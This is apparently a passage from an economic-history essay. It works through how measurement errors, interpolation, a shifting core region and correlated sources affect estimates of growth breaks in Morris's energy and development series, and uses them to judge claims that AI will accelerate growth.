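### The error in a growth rate

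Random errors do not cancel. Let A and B be estimates for two dates t years apart, so that the growth rate is (ln B − ln A) ÷ t. Suppose each logarithm has an independent random error of typical size e, which statisticians call its standard error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference between the logarithms has an error of √(e² + e²), or √2 × e. Dividing by the number of years gives

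error in the growth rate = √2 × e ÷ t

If estimates are typically 20 percent off, e is about 0.2, and the error in the growth rate between two estimates a century apart is about 0.28 percentage points a year. Energy capture grew by 0.88 percent a year in the nineteenth century, about three times this error. It grew by only 0.17 percent a year in the eighteenth, which is less than the error, so the true rate could easily have been zero or 0.4 percent.

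A break in the growth rate is harder to establish than growth itself because it depends on estimates for three dates instead of two. If the estimate for 1800 is too low, it understates growth before 1800 and overstates growth afterward. For readings A, B and C taken t years apart, the change in the growth rate is (ln C − 2 ln B + ln A) ÷ t. If the logarithm of each reading has an independent standard error of e, the standard error of that change is √6 × e ÷ t.

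The table applies these rules to Morris's energy series and gives the results in percentage points a year. Statisticians usually want a change to be at least twice its error. The last column assumes typical errors of 5 percent. About 95 percent of estimates would then fall within 10 percent of the truth, which is the accuracy Morris claims for 1700. The last row treats the figure for 2000 as exact because it comes from official statistics.

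| Comparison | Change in growth rate | Error if estimates are 20% off | Error if estimates are 5% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1700 with 1700–1800 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 1700–1800 with 1800–1900 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 1500–1800 with 1800–1900 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 1–1800 with 1800–2000 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the rise in growth is beyond reasonable doubt even with errors of 20 percent, but its date is much less certain. Moving the dividing line from 1800 to 1700 gives a change of 0.66 points with an error of 0.08, which is just as convincing. Comparing neighboring centuries would date the break better, but with errors of 20 percent, the change at 1800 is only about one and a half times its error.

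The figures can't show whether growth was already accelerating before 1800. To detect the change of 0.07 points between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, historians would need estimates typically within about 1.5 percent of the truth.

These calculations assume independent errors, but historians often base one estimate on those for nearby dates. If the errors at two dates have a correlation of r, the error in the growth rate is √(2 × (1 − r)) × e ÷ t. With 20 percent errors and a correlation of 0.8, the error in the growth rate falls from 0.28 to 0.13 percentage points. Growth can therefore be more certain than the levels, but only if the historian did not assume the growth rate in advance. Morris chose his figure for 1700 by assuming that energy capture grew faster in the eighteenth century than in the previous two, so the early acceleration in his series partly reflects that assumption.

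### Errors outside the margins

A figure can be badly wrong even when its estimated margin of error is narrow. Feinstein and Thomas estimated margins of error for Hoffmann's index of British industrial output. They judged that each industry's output figures could be off by anything from 10 percent, where customs or excise records existed, to 50 percent for the worst-documented industries, and they made similar judgments about the index's weights. Combining these errors gave growth of 3.2 to 4.4 percent a year for 1780–1801 and 2.2 to 3.3 percent for 1801–31, so industrial growth seemed to slow. When they assumed every component error was 1.5 times as large, the ranges widened to 2.7–4.7 and 1.8–3.6 percent, and the slowdown was no longer clear.

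Even the wider range for 1780–1801 excludes the rate of about 1.9 percent that later researchers found. Feinstein and Thomas then assumed that the industries Hoffmann had no data for grew at the average rate of industries other than cotton, iron and steel, and the range for 1780–1801 fell to 1.2–2.5 percent. This one change moved the estimate further than all the random errors they had allowed for.

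Estimates of English productivity have also changed with the method. In 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues found growth of 4 percent a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Their 2023 version put growth at 3 percent a decade until 1760 and 6 percent from 1770, and the final version put it at 2 percent until 1800 and 5 percent from 1810. All three versions date the start of growth to 1600, but the estimated rate before industrialization halved between the first and last, and the estimated acceleration moved from 1810 to 1770 and back to 1810.

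### Morris's test and a test for a break

Morris tested his social development index by shifting all the Western scores one way and all the Eastern scores the other.

| Western scores | Eastern scores | Which region leads |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | West for 92.5% of the time since the Ice Age, East from 541 to 1773 |
| 10% higher | 10% lower | West, except for seven centuries |
| 10% lower | 10% higher | West for 56% of the time |
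| 20% higher | 20% lower | West throughout |
| 20% lower | 20% higher | East for 90% of the time |

Morris concludes that his account of East and West would survive errors of 10 percent but not 20 percent. He considers errors that large impossible because they lead to absurd results, such as Rome in 1 CE scoring only 5 points less than industrial Japan in 1900. This check is reasonable but not independent, because he rejects those results using the same historical judgment that he used in setting the scores.

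Shifting the two regions' scores in opposite directions is a good way to test which region led, but it is almost useless for detecting a break over time. Raising every Western score by 10 percent increases the total for 1800 from 50.63 to 55.69 and the total for 1900 from 170.24 to 187.26, but the ratio between them is still 3.36. Every Western growth rate and every change in those rates also stay the same.

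A test for a break has to change one date and leave its neighbors alone. The bend at 1800 disappears if growth was equally fast in the centuries before and after, which requires the value for 1800 to be the geometric mean of the values for 1700 and 1900:

- For the whole index, this is √(40.98 × 170.24), or about 83.5. The true score would have to be 65 percent higher than Morris's 50.63.
- For energy capture, it is √(32,000 × 92,000), or about 54,300 kilocalories. The true figure would have to be 43 percent higher than his 38,000.

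Both errors are more than twice the 20 percent that Morris rules out. Even then, the break in energy capture would only move to 1700, when growth would jump from 0.10 to 0.53 percent a year. For growth to be steady from 1500 to 1900, energy capture would have to be 26 percent higher than Morris's figure in 1600, 56 percent higher in 1700 and 78 percent higher in 1800. That would put it at about 67,700 kilocalories in 1800, more than Wrigley's data imply for England and Wales in the 1850s. Wrigley leaves out raw materials, but coal use grew rapidly between 1800 and the 1850s, so the higher figure for 1800 is very hard to believe.

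### Readings a century apart

Suppose an index grows by 0.2 percent a year until 1770 and by 1.2 percent a year afterward. A historian with only one reading per century would find average growth of 0.2 percent in the seventeenth century, 0.5 percent in the eighteenth and 1.2 percent in the nineteenth, so the sudden break would look like a gradual acceleration. If the change came in 1830 instead, the averages would be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 percent. The break would then look smaller than it was and appear to come in 1800, thirty years too early.

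Morris's index gives scores at thousand-year intervals until 4000 BCE, and at intervals of a century only from 1400 BCE. He chose the intervals to compare East and West, and says that annual data for the twentieth century would add little to that comparison. Annual data would be much more useful for a comparison with AI, because its supporters expect it to transform the economy in a decade.

The error in a growth rate gets larger as the interval between readings gets shorter. If each reading has an error of 20 percent, readings 25 years apart give an error of 1.1 percentage points a year, which is more than the annual growth rate of energy capture in any century before 2000. More frequent estimates help only if they are more accurate or numerous enough for their random errors to average out.

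### Interpolation

Researchers often fill the gaps between readings by interpolation, usually with a straight line. If an index doubles from 100 to 200 in one century and from 200 to 400 in the next, its average growth rate is the same in both. But straight-line interpolation adds one point a year in the first century and two in the second, so annual growth appears to fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent during the first century, then jump back to 1 percent at the start of the second. Someone who treated the interpolated figures as real data would find a break in growth at the date of the middle reading.

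Interpolation also makes the past look less volatile. Dezhbakhsh and Levy (2026), in *Interpolation and Prewar-Postwar Output Volatility and Shock-Persistence Debate*, found that in five standard models of economic time series, straight-line interpolation reduced the size of yearly fluctuations and made the effects of shocks appear to last longer.

The simplest case is a random walk, in which each year's change is independent of the others. If the variance of a yearly change is v, the variance of a ten-year change is 10v. Interpolating between readings ten years apart gives each year a tenth of the ten-year change, so the variance of a yearly change becomes 10v ÷ 100, or v ÷ 10. The typical yearly movement shrinks to about 32 percent of its true size, or to 10 percent if the readings are a century apart.

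Interpolation is common in the historical record. The United States took its Census of Manufactures only once a decade from 1869 to 1899. Dezhbakhsh and Levy examined the national sources behind Maddison's 1982 output data and found some form of linear interpolation in the data for most of the countries they checked. An ordinary boom in today's quarterly figures can look exceptional beside data smoothed in this way. One remedy is to average recent growth over the same interval as the historical readings, but a century-long average for AI will not be available until the 2120s.

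Filling gaps with steady percentage growth avoids the false jumps but assumes that growth was steady. Guinnane reports that McEvedy and Jones gave 35 percent of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. Their rounding also adds error. They put Portugal's population at 900,000 in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39 percent, but Guinnane calculates that the rounding allows for a rise of anywhere from 19 to 58 percent.

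### A core region that moves

Morris's Western core moves from northwest Europe to the United States between 1800 and 2000. An invented example shows how a change of leader affects growth.

| | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old leader | 40 | 90 | 110 |
| New leader | 30 | 80 | 230 |
| Leading region at each date | 40 | 90 | 230 |

In the twentieth century, the old leading region grew 1.2-fold and the new one 2.9-fold, while the series that tracks whichever region leads grew 2.6-fold. Whenever the lead changes, such a series grows faster than the old leader and more slowly than the new one, so it doesn't measure the growth of either region.

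The moving core does not explain the bend in energy capture around 1800, because Malanima's world estimates bend at about the same time. The moving core matters more for the twentieth century, whose growth rate is the usual starting point for comparisons with AI.

Choosing the region with the highest score can also add a systematic error. If two regions have the same true score and each estimate has a random error of 20 percent, the higher estimate will be about 11 percent too high on average. With three regions, it will be about 17 percent too high. Because estimates for earlier dates are less accurate, this would inflate early scores more than recent ones and make long-run growth look too slow. Morris chose his core regions partly on general historical grounds, which should reduce the effect.

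### Series that share their errors

If energy, population and GDP all bend upward, the three series seem to confirm one another. How much they do so depends on whether their errors are independent. The average of n estimates, each with an error of e and a correlation of r with the others, has an error of

e × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

If four estimates each have an error of 20 percent and the errors are independent, their average has an error of about 10 percent. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of about 18 percent, which is hardly better than a single estimate.

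The long-run series for population and GDP rely heavily on McEvedy and Jones, and Morris used Maddison's population figures to calculate energy capture per person in 1800 and 1900. An error in population can therefore spread to all three series, though not always in the same direction. If the population figure for 1800 is too high, total GDP will be too high, but energy per person will be too low.

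Guinnane shows how copied figures can affect a conclusion. McEvedy and Jones gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and gave Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. Later researchers made more copies by dividing regional totals among modern countries. In a well-known study of whether the potato increased population in the Old World, about three-quarters of the African figures were produced this way. When Guinnane removed them, the estimated effect of the potato was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

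### Errors in the baseline

An error in an estimate for the distant past can change the verdict on AI without changing the measured size of industrialization. The next table varies only Morris's estimate of energy capture in 1700. The last column multiplies the twentieth century's growth rate of 0.92 percent by the factor by which growth rose after 1800.

| Estimate for 1700 | Growth, 1700–1800 | Extra years of progress, 1800–1900 | Growth AI needs to match the ratio |
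|---|---|---|---|
| 28,800 (10% lower) | 0.28% | 219 | 2.9% |
| 32,000 (Morris) | 0.17% | 415 | 4.7% |
| 35,200 (10% higher) | 0.08% | 1,055 | 10.6% |

In every row, energy capture rises by 54,000 kilocalories, or 2.42-fold, during the nineteenth century. Yet an error Morris considers possible changes AI's target from 2.9 to 10.6 percent a year. The ratio of growth rates is this sensitive because its denominator is so close to zero that a small error changes it by a large proportion.

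The difference between growth rates varies much less than the ratio or the years measure. It ranges from 0.61 to 0.81 percentage points across the three rows, so AI would have to raise growth to between 1.5 and 1.7 percent a year. Anyone who uses either of the other two measures should therefore give a range for the target.

Longer baselines are also sensitive to measurement error. If energy capture in Rome was 10,000 kilocalories, as Malanima's side of the dispute implies, and Morris's later figures are right, the nineteenth century's lead over the average trend since 1 CE falls from about 7,700 extra years of progress to about 1,100. Errors in ancient population estimates can also affect whether the data show any early acceleration, as in Garfinkel's critique, and so whether rapid growth from AI would look like a return to an old trend or a departure from it.

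### Errors at the modern end

Modern GDP figures are far more accurate than historical ones, but people judge AI over much shorter periods. If the level of GDP has a random error of 0.1 percent, the annual growth rate calculated from two consecutive quarters has an error of √2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.6 percentage points. When American growth for the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, the level of GDP changed by only about 0.2 percent. Over ten years, even a 1 percent error in the level would add an error of only 0.14 points to annual growth, too little to hide a decade of growth at nearly 8 percent, the rate at which AI would match Britain's acceleration.

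The first GDP estimates may also be slow to show a sudden change in growth. The *Significance* article *How to communicate the uncertainty in economic statistics* explains that the first American estimate, published a month after the quarter ends, combines the available data with extensions of recent trends. If growth suddenly sped up, those extensions would tend to understate it until later estimates replaced them. Peter van Bergeijk of Erasmus University Rotterdam finds that better methods have not made macroeconomic statistics more accurate overall, because the economy has changed and new, complex activities are hard to measure. He adds that statistical offices rarely publish measures of error, although the pioneers of national accounting did.

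Revisions may never capture quality improvements that statisticians have not priced. A comparison can go wrong if it corrects for these improvements in one period but not the other. World output grew by about 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, faster than the twentieth century's 2.9 percent in DeLong's unadjusted series but about the same as the 3.6 percent in his series adjusted for new goods. The recent figure is unadjusted, so comparing it with the adjusted series hides an acceleration.

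If statisticians miss the same amount of quality improvement every year, a break in growth still shows up in official figures. Suppose those figures have always understated growth by 0.7 percentage points. Measured growth is then too low both before and after AI arrives, but the change between the two periods is correct. If AI raised the understatement to 1.7 points, official figures would understate the acceleration by one point, which is more than the 0.76 points by which growth in Britain's income per person rose in 1822.
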